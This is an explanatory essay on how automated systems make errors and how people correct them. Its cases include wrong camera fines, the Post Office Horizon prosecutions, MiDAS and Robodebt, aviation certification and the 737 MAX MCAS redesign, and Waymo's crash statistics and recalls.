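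In New York, paying a wrong bus camera ticket can make later fines higher. A first violation costs $50, and the fine rises with each further violation within 12 months, to $250 for the fifth and any after that. Someone who pays a wrong first ticket to avoid the trouble of contesting it will pay $100 instead of $50 for a genuine violation in that period.

Winning an appeal may not stop further tickets, because cancelling one citation leaves in place the faulty record that the next one is based on. A disabled man in Chautauqua County, in the far west of New York State, received more than a dozen citations from New York City because the plate number in them was also on a city bus. The city admits that he should not have been ticketed, according to the Post-Journal's *County resident given citations for license plate* (2026).

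### What appeal counts leave out

Authorities often cite a low number of appeals as a sign that their tickets are sound. In Buffalo, drivers have contested only about 7 to 9 per cent of more than 52,000 tickets. The New York figures show how little this proves. Owners challenged 14 per cent of the on-bus camera tickets from 2022 and 2023, and the outcomes were:

| Result of the challenge | Tickets | Share of challenges |
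|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 16,303 | 51% |
| Not guilty | 13,127 | 41% |
| Reduced fine | 2,394 | 8% |

Successful challenges amount to less than 6 per cent of all tickets. That would be the error rate only if people successfully challenged every wrong ticket and no correct ones. If the unchallenged tickets were wrong as often as the challenged ones, the rate would be 41 per cent, which is surely too high, because people with a good defence are more likely to challenge a ticket. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

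Suppose a wrong setting produces 1,000 wrong tickets, and the recipients challenge them and win at the average rates for New York vehicle owners. About 140 would challenge their tickets and about 57 would win. The other 943 tickets would look valid in the statistics, especially the 83 that an official had upheld. Han's unsuccessful challenges would likewise have made his tickets look valid until a television station took up his case.

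A "not guilty" result does not prove that the camera made a mistake. The camera may have recorded the car correctly while the driver had a lawful reason to stop, or an official may have given the driver the benefit of the doubt. Appeals can reveal patterns, such as several complaints about one street, but to measure the error rate, an authority has to check a random sample of all tickets, including those that people paid.

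### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette.

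Under the present rule, which dates from 2000, courts presume that software was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The prosecution must then prove that it was. But the fault reports and logs a defendant needs usually belong to the organisation that runs the software.

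The Post Office prosecutions show the consequences. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, wrongly showed money missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran them. More than 900 people were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* recounts that some went to prison and some took their own lives.

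The presumption was only part of the cause. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew about the system's faults. Disclosure would have given defendants the means to rebut the presumption. A rule that makes the defendant find the fault works badly when the prosecutor is hiding it. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through a statute of 24 May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

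Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on changing the presumption. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption increasingly unfit. The ministry worried that cases would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, and it mentioned driving offences as an area where many prosecutions rely on computer evidence. It promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", but in 2026 it still listed the call for evidence as closed, without an outcome.

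Reform might not help many drivers. The ministry proposed to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs, video and breathalyser readings. A camera's photograph would fall outside the new rule, and a radar reading probably would too, because it is similar to a breathalyser reading. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the speed limit that the software applied, which was the source of several of the worst camera errors.

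### What Article 22 gives a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The right has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, the law must contain suitable safeguards. A fine has legal effects, so a country that wants fully automatic fines under the GDPR needs such a law. A separate EU directive sets a similar rule for police processing data to prosecute crimes.

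Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a public authority could avoid Article 22 by employing someone to approve everything. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides.

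This is a sensible standard, but a person with a ticket can do little to check whether it has been met, since the letter does not record how long the reviewer looked. Article 22 also would not have corrected New York's map. A reviewer who uses the same wrong settings may reach the same wrong answer.

### Michigan's fraud accusations

Wrong automated decisions can survive review and appeal even when no camera is involved, as happened in two benefits systems. Both compared records and treated a mismatch as evidence against a person.

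In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants had reported with data from employers. Claimants later sued, and a federal appeals court described their allegations in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). They said that when the records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to answer, and recorded fraud if no answer arrived or if the answers matched its rules for fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit.

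Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after finding work. The system treated people who did not respond as guilty, even if they had never seen the accusation. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, often after the deadline for an ordinary appeal had passed. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, Bridge Michigan reports.

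MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that a state review of some of these cases found 93 per cent were wrong. A larger review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people and led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). That article gives a reversal rate of 85 per cent, which probably applies only to cases the computer decided alone. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) reports that staff had some involvement in 22,589 cases, 44 per cent of which were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. The cases involving staff still included thousands of false accusations.

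The agency also gained from the penalties. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. MIRS News Service links the rise to MiDAS.

Claimants sued in 2015. The state fought the case until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the claimants could receive money damages, and then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to share the settlement and recover more than the state had taken from them, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Others whom MiDAS had wrongly accused got nothing from the settlement, which covered only people whose money the state first took after a cut-off date, Michigan Public (2022) reports.

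### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a basic arithmetic error. Welfare payments depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office's data showed income for a longer period, often a whole year. The government divided that income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$13,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is

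13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight,

so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The tax figure is accurate and so is every report the person made. The method gives the right answer only for people whose income was steady, and people who move in and out of work are the ones most likely to need benefits.

Before the scheme, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt moved that work to the recipients, who received a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not respond or could not supply the details, the system used the average. Some no longer had payslips from years earlier, some had worked for businesses that had closed, and some letters went to old addresses.

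Successful objections did not stop the department from using averaging on everyone else. In several cases, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal against them, which would have brought the question before a higher body. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging did not comply with the law.

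The scheme collapsed after Deanna Amato, a recipient, took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In a later class action, the court found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of that amount. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million settlement. After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

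## How safety is assured before and after deployment

Safety assurance means showing before deployment that people will rarely need to correct an automated system, and checking afterwards whether that was true. Such corrections come after the system has acted, as when a driver appeals a camera-issued fine or a pilot uses the trim switches after the system has moved the aircraft's tail. Aviation has the most exact methods for this assurance.

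### How rare a failure has to be

An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each system can fail, rates the effects on the four-class scale and has to show that each failure is rare enough for its class. The usual limits are average failure rates per flight hour. The last column applies them to a hypothetical fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day.

| Class | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | How often the fleet could have the failure |
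|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Every 10 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every 6 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every 11 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Every 1,100 years |

The rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, gives one in a billion as the approximate value of that term. The number comes from old accident records. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total among them:

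1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion.

The 100 was a round guess, so the target is less precise than it looks.

Designers have to assume that any one part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, so they cannot allow a single point of failure. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) adds that they should also assume further failures on the same flight, including hidden ones, unless the combination is extremely improbable. It warns that one protective technique is seldom enough.

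Engineers estimate the probability of a combination of failures by drawing a fault tree. They start from the unwanted event and work down through its possible causes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) sums up this approach as "how could it happen". Engineers add the probabilities of causes that could each produce the event alone, which is a close approximation when the probabilities are small. They multiply the probabilities of independent causes that must all occur to produce it.

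Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate to put in a fault tree. Aviation regulators therefore control how companies develop it. The industry standard, DO-178C, sets five levels of rigour according to the hazard class. Software that could cause a catastrophe has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them checked by someone other than the developer. Software that could have a "major" effect has to meet 62, with 5 checked independently, and its testing is lighter. Sassofia (2023) notes that regulators have extended this kind of control from software to whole aircraft functions as systems have become more integrated.

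### Two sensors with a shared cause

Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion,

which is ten times better than the catastrophic target. Now suppose that 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice or a maintenance mistake. Those alone happen at a rate of

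1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million,

which is 1,000 times worse than the first result and 100 times worse than the target. A third sensor with the same weakness would not help. To meet the target, the shared causes would have to account for no more than about one failure in 10,000, and few companies have enough data to show that. The ice that blocked two sensors on Lufthansa 1829 was a shared cause of this kind.

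Hidden failures also raise the probability of losing both sensors. If the second sensor is only a backup and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 500 hours on average. The backup is then out of action about 0.5 per cent of the time, and the probability of losing both rises to about 1 in 20 million per hour, even if the two failures have no shared cause.

### How a wrong rating weakens the later steps

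The hazard class determines the probability limit, the need for backup sensors and the rigour of the software checks. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS movement "major", which allowed the fault to happen 10,000 times as often as a "catastrophic" rating would have. The later steps would not necessarily expose the mistake, because software can match its specification perfectly, and pass tests confirming this, even if the specification is based on the wrong hazard class.

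The rating also includes an unstated estimate of human reliability. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and kills everyone unless the crew responds correctly, crews may fail no more than once in 10,000 times if the aircraft is to meet the target for catastrophic failures. Nobody had evidence that crews would respond anywhere near that reliably to an MCAS fault. The NTSB (2019) asked the FAA to develop better ways of testing such assumptions and to review the ones its guidance already allowed. It also wanted the makers of all other US-certified airliners to recheck their assessments, and it asked the FAA to alert regulators abroad.

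### Why a clean test record proves little

Showing by experiment that crews fail less than once in 10,000 times would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a single failure. The reason applies to any test of a rare event. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials with no failures, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

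To demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, an aircraft type would have to fly 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. Because testing for that long is impractical, aviation relies heavily on analysis and on control of the development process, although neither measures the failure rate directly.

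Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same calculation to road deaths in 2016. American drivers then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles. Both figures assume that the software stays the same throughout, which no company would want.

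### What driverless mileage shows so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's first figure. At the old national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in that distance. *Data* (2026), an Arizona newspaper article, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. That death is little evidence of how well the robotaxi drives, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include it. Even if it were the only death, a total that low could be due to chance, since human drivers with an expected total of three would have one death or none about a fifth of the time.

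Waymo says in its FAQ that it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The simulation is useful evidence about known types of crash, but it can't reveal new types that the software might cause.

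The evidence on lesser crashes is much stronger. The counts below are approximate and follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Head-on, with an airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | Not statistically significant |

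Head-on crashes matter most for assessing the risk of driving in the oncoming lane, but there is too little data on them to show an improvement. The data also include head-on crashes in which the other driver crossed the line.

In a September 2026 post, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The direction of the result is hard to dispute, but the number is an estimate that depends on the assumption that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the expected total for human drivers would be about 696, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

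Waymo's staff developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, provided an independent check. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and trivial contacts, then judged which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo drove few miles, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

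*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an article by journalists at Understanding AI, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The software's mistakes were mostly from being too cautious, which can still be dangerous. One car that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The review relies largely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

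All this applies only to Waymo on ordinary city streets. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its cities get hardly any snow. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and tired ones, so the figures do not show that the software is better than a sober, attentive driver. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

### What learned perception adds

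Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements, and engineers trace each part of the code to one of them. A network that learns to recognise pedestrians has no equivalent requirements, because nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a person. The training examples serve as the specification instead. If no example shows someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road, the specification has a gap that inspecting the code will not reveal.

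More training data helps only slowly with rare conditions. If there were 1,000 different ones, such as a flooded lane or a lorry carrying traffic lights, and a car met each of them on average once in a million miles, training data from 500,000 miles would contain no example of about 61 per cent of them. The car would meet one of the missing conditions roughly every 1,650 miles. Test data from the same roads would have much the same gaps, so the test score would be reassuring despite them.

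Retraining can also change how the car drives in other situations, so the miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence that the new one is safe. Waymo combines the records of many versions, which is reasonable for judging the service over time but can hide a fault in the latest release.

### Three standards for cars

ISO 26262, one of several car industry safety standards, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a steering motor that turns the wheels without a command. Engineers use it to rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how well people can control it. The ratings determine a safety level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous design and testing.

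The control rating can change the result considerably. For a fault that could kill people in everyday driving, the level is D if fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could avoid harm, but only B if at least 99 per cent could. In the earlier drift example, an estimated 99.5 per cent of drivers steering by hand would react in time to stay out of the oncoming car's path, compared with 86 per cent of those using driver assistance. An engineer who used the manual drivers' reactions to rate an assisted car would make much the same mistake as Boeing and choose B where the standard calls for D.

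A camera that follows an old lane line in low sun has not malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 offers little help. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a working system is not good enough for the situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers must search for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the known ones and give evidence that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The 3/n limit applies again to the evidence about unknown conditions.

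UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It doesn't set specific tests or a pass mark. It includes long lists of things for the company to consider, such as unusual pedestrians, worn sensors and poor maintenance. It also requires an independent assessment, and measurements after release that would show if an assumption in the argument was wrong.

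A company may write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

### New rules for driverless cars and machine learning

The United Nations has adopted this approach for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method of checking that vehicles meet them.

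Two instruments exist because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 (final text tracked by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) suits countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. A parallel technical regulation can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, produce a safety case, and monitor and report after release.

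The rules require companies to explain and document their reasoning, but cannot remove the statistical limits on testing. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

Aviation has moved more slowly on machine learning. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, which cover only systems that assist people or work with them. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and recommends starting with low-risk applications. Neither document gives manufacturers an established way to certify a neural network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

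### What a camera's certificate covers

A speed camera has a far simpler task, and authorities can test it thoroughly. For type approval, they test a model's speed readings against an independent reference, usually at different speeds, in different weather and under electrical interference. Calibration then checks that an individual device still measures correctly. In Germany, the usual tolerance is 3 km/h up to 100 km/h and 3 per cent above that.

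These tests check the camera's speed measurement but not the speed limit it applies. A camera can therefore pass every test and still issue a false fine if its timetable of limits is wrong or if it updates later than the sign it is connected to, as happened before England withdrew its motorway cameras.

Random checks are a poor way to find such a fault. The English cameras produced about one wrong activation in 2,260, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 36 per cent chance of containing one. Even then, the checker would have needed to know what the sign had displayed. A test that changed the limit repeatedly while cars passed would have focused on the seconds when the fault could occur. Authorities therefore need to approve the whole chain from sign to notice, and retest it whenever any part changes.

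### Do speed cameras reduce crashes?

Speed cameras appear to save lives, which is a reason to fix these systems instead of abandoning them. A Cochrane review by Wilson and colleagues (2010) gathered 35 studies from several countries. In those that measured crashes near cameras, total crashes fell by 8 to 49 per cent, and crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11 to 44 per cent. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated their quality as moderate at best.

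The effect of speed cameras is hard to measure, mainly because authorities often install them after an unusually bad year. If a road averages five crashes a year and gets a camera after a year with nine, the number will probably fall even if the camera does nothing. Better studies correct for this by using several years of data and comparable roads. Høye's meta-analysis (2014) estimated that fixed cameras reduced crashes by about 20 per cent. Cameras that measure average speed over a distance reduced crashes causing death or serious injury by about 56 per cent, perhaps because drivers cannot avoid a ticket by braking at the camera and speeding up again.

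The size of the effect is uncertain, but its consistent direction makes a benefit likely. None of that benefit depends on tickets issued in error, so it isn't a reason to refuse refunds for them.

### Who does the checking

Every method described so far depends on someone's judgement, and that person may work for the company whose product is under review. The FAA lets approved manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives checked compliance for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA delegates this work because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and because the agency would need a much larger staff to check every part itself.

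The arrangement is riskier where a judgement affects cost or schedule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to control. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure. Some representatives knew that a pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in the simulator test but did not tell the FAA.

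The committee's staff were Democrats investigating an agency under a Republican administration, but an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had reached a related conclusion in 2019. The panel found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. An assessor from outside Boeing would have had the same problem without full information. The 2020 law on aircraft certification addressed both weaknesses by giving the FAA more say over who may act as a representative and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

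American driverless cars get less outside scrutiny before release because no federal agency approves their driving software in advance. Waymo's own safety board decides whether its software is ready and whether to recall it.

### What comes to light after deployment

A recall shows what the earlier checks missed. Airbus recalled the A320 only after passengers had been hurt, but two of Waymo's 2026 recalls followed incidents in which, according to the company's filings, its cars drove into danger but did not necessarily crash.

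On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. A test that counted only correct detections would have passed the car despite its wrong decision to continue. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. It later recalled 3,791 systems and was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

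The other recall took longer. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. Those changes evidently did not fix the whole problem, because on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

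Waymo's published crash comparison could not have revealed this fault, because it leaves out freeways. Even on city streets, a low overall crash rate can hide a dangerous response to one unusual situation. Federal investigators therefore also examine individual incidents. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

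The federal database of crash reports exists mainly to find defects, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) considers it inadequate for continuous monitoring if driverless fleets grow much larger. IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes and found that only 22 per cent were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police.

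## How to design an override that works

Testing never finds every fault, so some will reach the people who fly, drive or get tickets. Designers can make the override easier to use, or they can limit the harm the system can do before anyone overrides it. Boeing relied mainly on the second approach when it redesigned MCAS, the trim software behind the two 737 MAX crashes.

### The redesigned MCAS

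The US regulator, the FAA, lifted its grounding of the MAX in November 2020, after 20 months. Its review of the redesign (FAA, 2020) listed seven safety issues and the fix for each.

The new software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system for the remainder of the flight, and a warning light comes on. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because readings from healthy sensors on opposite sides of the nose can differ slightly. A smaller limit would switch off a working system, and a larger one would miss more errors. On the two fatal flights, the readings differed by about 21 and 59 degrees.

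MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can act again only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold. Releasing the trim switches no longer resets it. In the earlier example, the pilot put back 1.5 units after each movement of 2.5. With the new software, the trim would fall from 5.5 to 3.0, return to 4.5 and stay there. MCAS also activates only if the angle rises from low to high after the flaps are up and the pilots are flying by hand. A sensor that was already reading too high by then, as on both fatal flights, should therefore not trigger it.

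Another limit stops MCAS and speed trim if the stabilizer moves past a set position. Unlike the old limit, it applies to the total movement, so the elevators keep enough range for pilots to control the nose with the column alone.

Boeing and the FAA also found a very rare computer fault that could move the stabilizer wrongly even when the sensors were working. A monitor across the two flight control computers now detects and stops wrong trim commands.

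| Change | Condition it serves | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two sensors | Understanding, time | A light reports the failure, and the stabilizer does not move, so the crew have nothing urgent to counter |
| One activation per event | Understanding, time | The movement no longer stops and restarts after each correction |
| Limit on stabilizer position | A control that works | Pulling the column is enough to hold the nose up |
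| Cross-computer monitor | Time | It stops a wrong command without waiting for the crew |
| "AOA DISAGREE" message on every aircraft | Noticing, understanding | It points the crew to the sensors |

These changes follow a principle that the FAA set for the stabilizer system: after any foreseeable failure, safe flight must be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure". Boeing asked the agency to clarify this wording because crews have to respond to any fault within some amount of time. The FAA (2020) kept the wording in the final rule that required the changes, explaining that the old design had required pilots to use the trim or cutout switches in a particular way and fairly quickly, while the new one requires them to use only the column.

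Bainbridge argued in 1983 that a failure lasting only seconds needs an automatic response. The FAA adopted much the same idea, but only for one system on one aircraft, not as a general certification rule. It also tested the redesign under more realistic conditions than Boeing had originally used. Airline pilots of varying experience flew the simulator, and the simulated failures included the accompanying false stall warnings.

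### What the redesign left unchanged

The FAA received about 230 submissions on its proposal. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2020) called the engineering fixes sound, but it and many other commenters asked for more.

The British pilots' union BALPA and families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. Software that compares two sensors can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which sensor is right. The FAA replied that switching off MCAS is enough because the MAX can fly and land safely without it. This is a good answer for MCAS but a weaker one for the whole cockpit, because the pilots may still see a false stall warning and two different airspeed readings.

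*Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), by the European regulator EASA, found that each generation of the 737 depended more on angle-of-attack data than the last, and that the design relied heavily on crews to manage the failure of a single sensor. Simulator sessions confirmed that the original checklist for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much work. EASA also found weaknesses in the alerting system, which uses separate lights where a modern airliner has one central display. It judged neither problem unsafe once Boeing had revised the procedures and training, but it obtained a commitment to further improvements.

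The regulators disagreed about the stick shaker, which had rattled throughout both fatal flights. EASA allowed crews to silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA refused to add this step because pilots cannot easily reach the breakers from their seats and might pull the wrong one. A proper switch addresses both regulators' concerns, and Canada required such a switch, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026).

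Boeing has put that switch in the larger MAX 10, along with five software monitors that check whether each sensor is working properly. At take-off, for example, the sensor's vane should swing briefly to a high angle. If it doesn't, the software rejects the data and displays "AOA FAIL" for the left or right side. This partly meets the request for a third sensor, since the software can identify which of the two is wrong. Boeing says its engineers searched several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is a useful test against known faults, but Boeing ran it itself, and it doesn't show how often the monitors would reject a healthy sensor by mistake.

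US law will extend these changes to the whole MAX fleet. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) states that new aircraft must have them one year after the MAX 10's certification, and all MAX aircraft in operation three years after it. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026), so the deadlines are October 2027 and October 2029, the second 11 years after the Lion Air crash.

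Pilots asked for the 737 MAX to have separate cutout switches, like those on older 737s, but did not get them. On the older planes, one switch disconnects the computers from the trim motor and leaves the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnects both, which left the Ethiopian crew dependent on a hand wheel they could not turn. The FAA replied that the new software disables MCAS by itself, so crews should rarely need the switches. It had also measured the strength of a range of men and women and found the force needed to turn the wheel acceptable, as did EASA. The pilots still have the better argument, because the FAA's reply covers the failures that engineers foresaw, while separate switches would also help with unforeseen ones.

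### Failing by acting and failing by letting go

The original MCAS failed by moving the tail when it should have done nothing. The new version is designed to switch itself off in most failures. The aircraft then flies normally, except that the control column resists less than the rules require when the pilots pull hard or approach a stall.

Another MAX fault, which became public in autumn 2026, could cause automated flight guidance to disengage when pilots abandoned a landing (CBS News, *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*). The autopilot then switches to a simpler way of controlling pitch, which gives the crew more to do, according to Versprille (2026), in *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk*. An FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern because, the agency said, pilots keep full control of the aircraft and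 the indications they receive are "clear and unambiguous".

Those reasons cover three of the four conditions for a usable override: noticing the fault, understanding it and having a control that works. The fourth, time, is the weak point, because an abandoned landing happens near the ground, when the crew are already busy. Boeing agreed to send airlines a bulletin and work with them on a procedure for restoring the automation. Versprille reports that United Airlines refused to take new aircraft with the affected software. That was reasonable caution, but it is not evidence that the FAA was wrong. The fault does not push the aircraft towards the ground, so a crew that reacts slowly loses some help but does not have to counteract the automation.

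Handing control back to a person can still be fatal if nobody takes over properly. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the pilots could have flown the Airbus A330 level by hand. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up until the wing stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

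A driver-assistance system that switches off in the middle of a bend creates a similar problem, but the driver has much less time to respond. An empty robotaxi has no driver to hand control to, so the system must also be able to stop the car safely.

### Limits, monitors and instinctive controls

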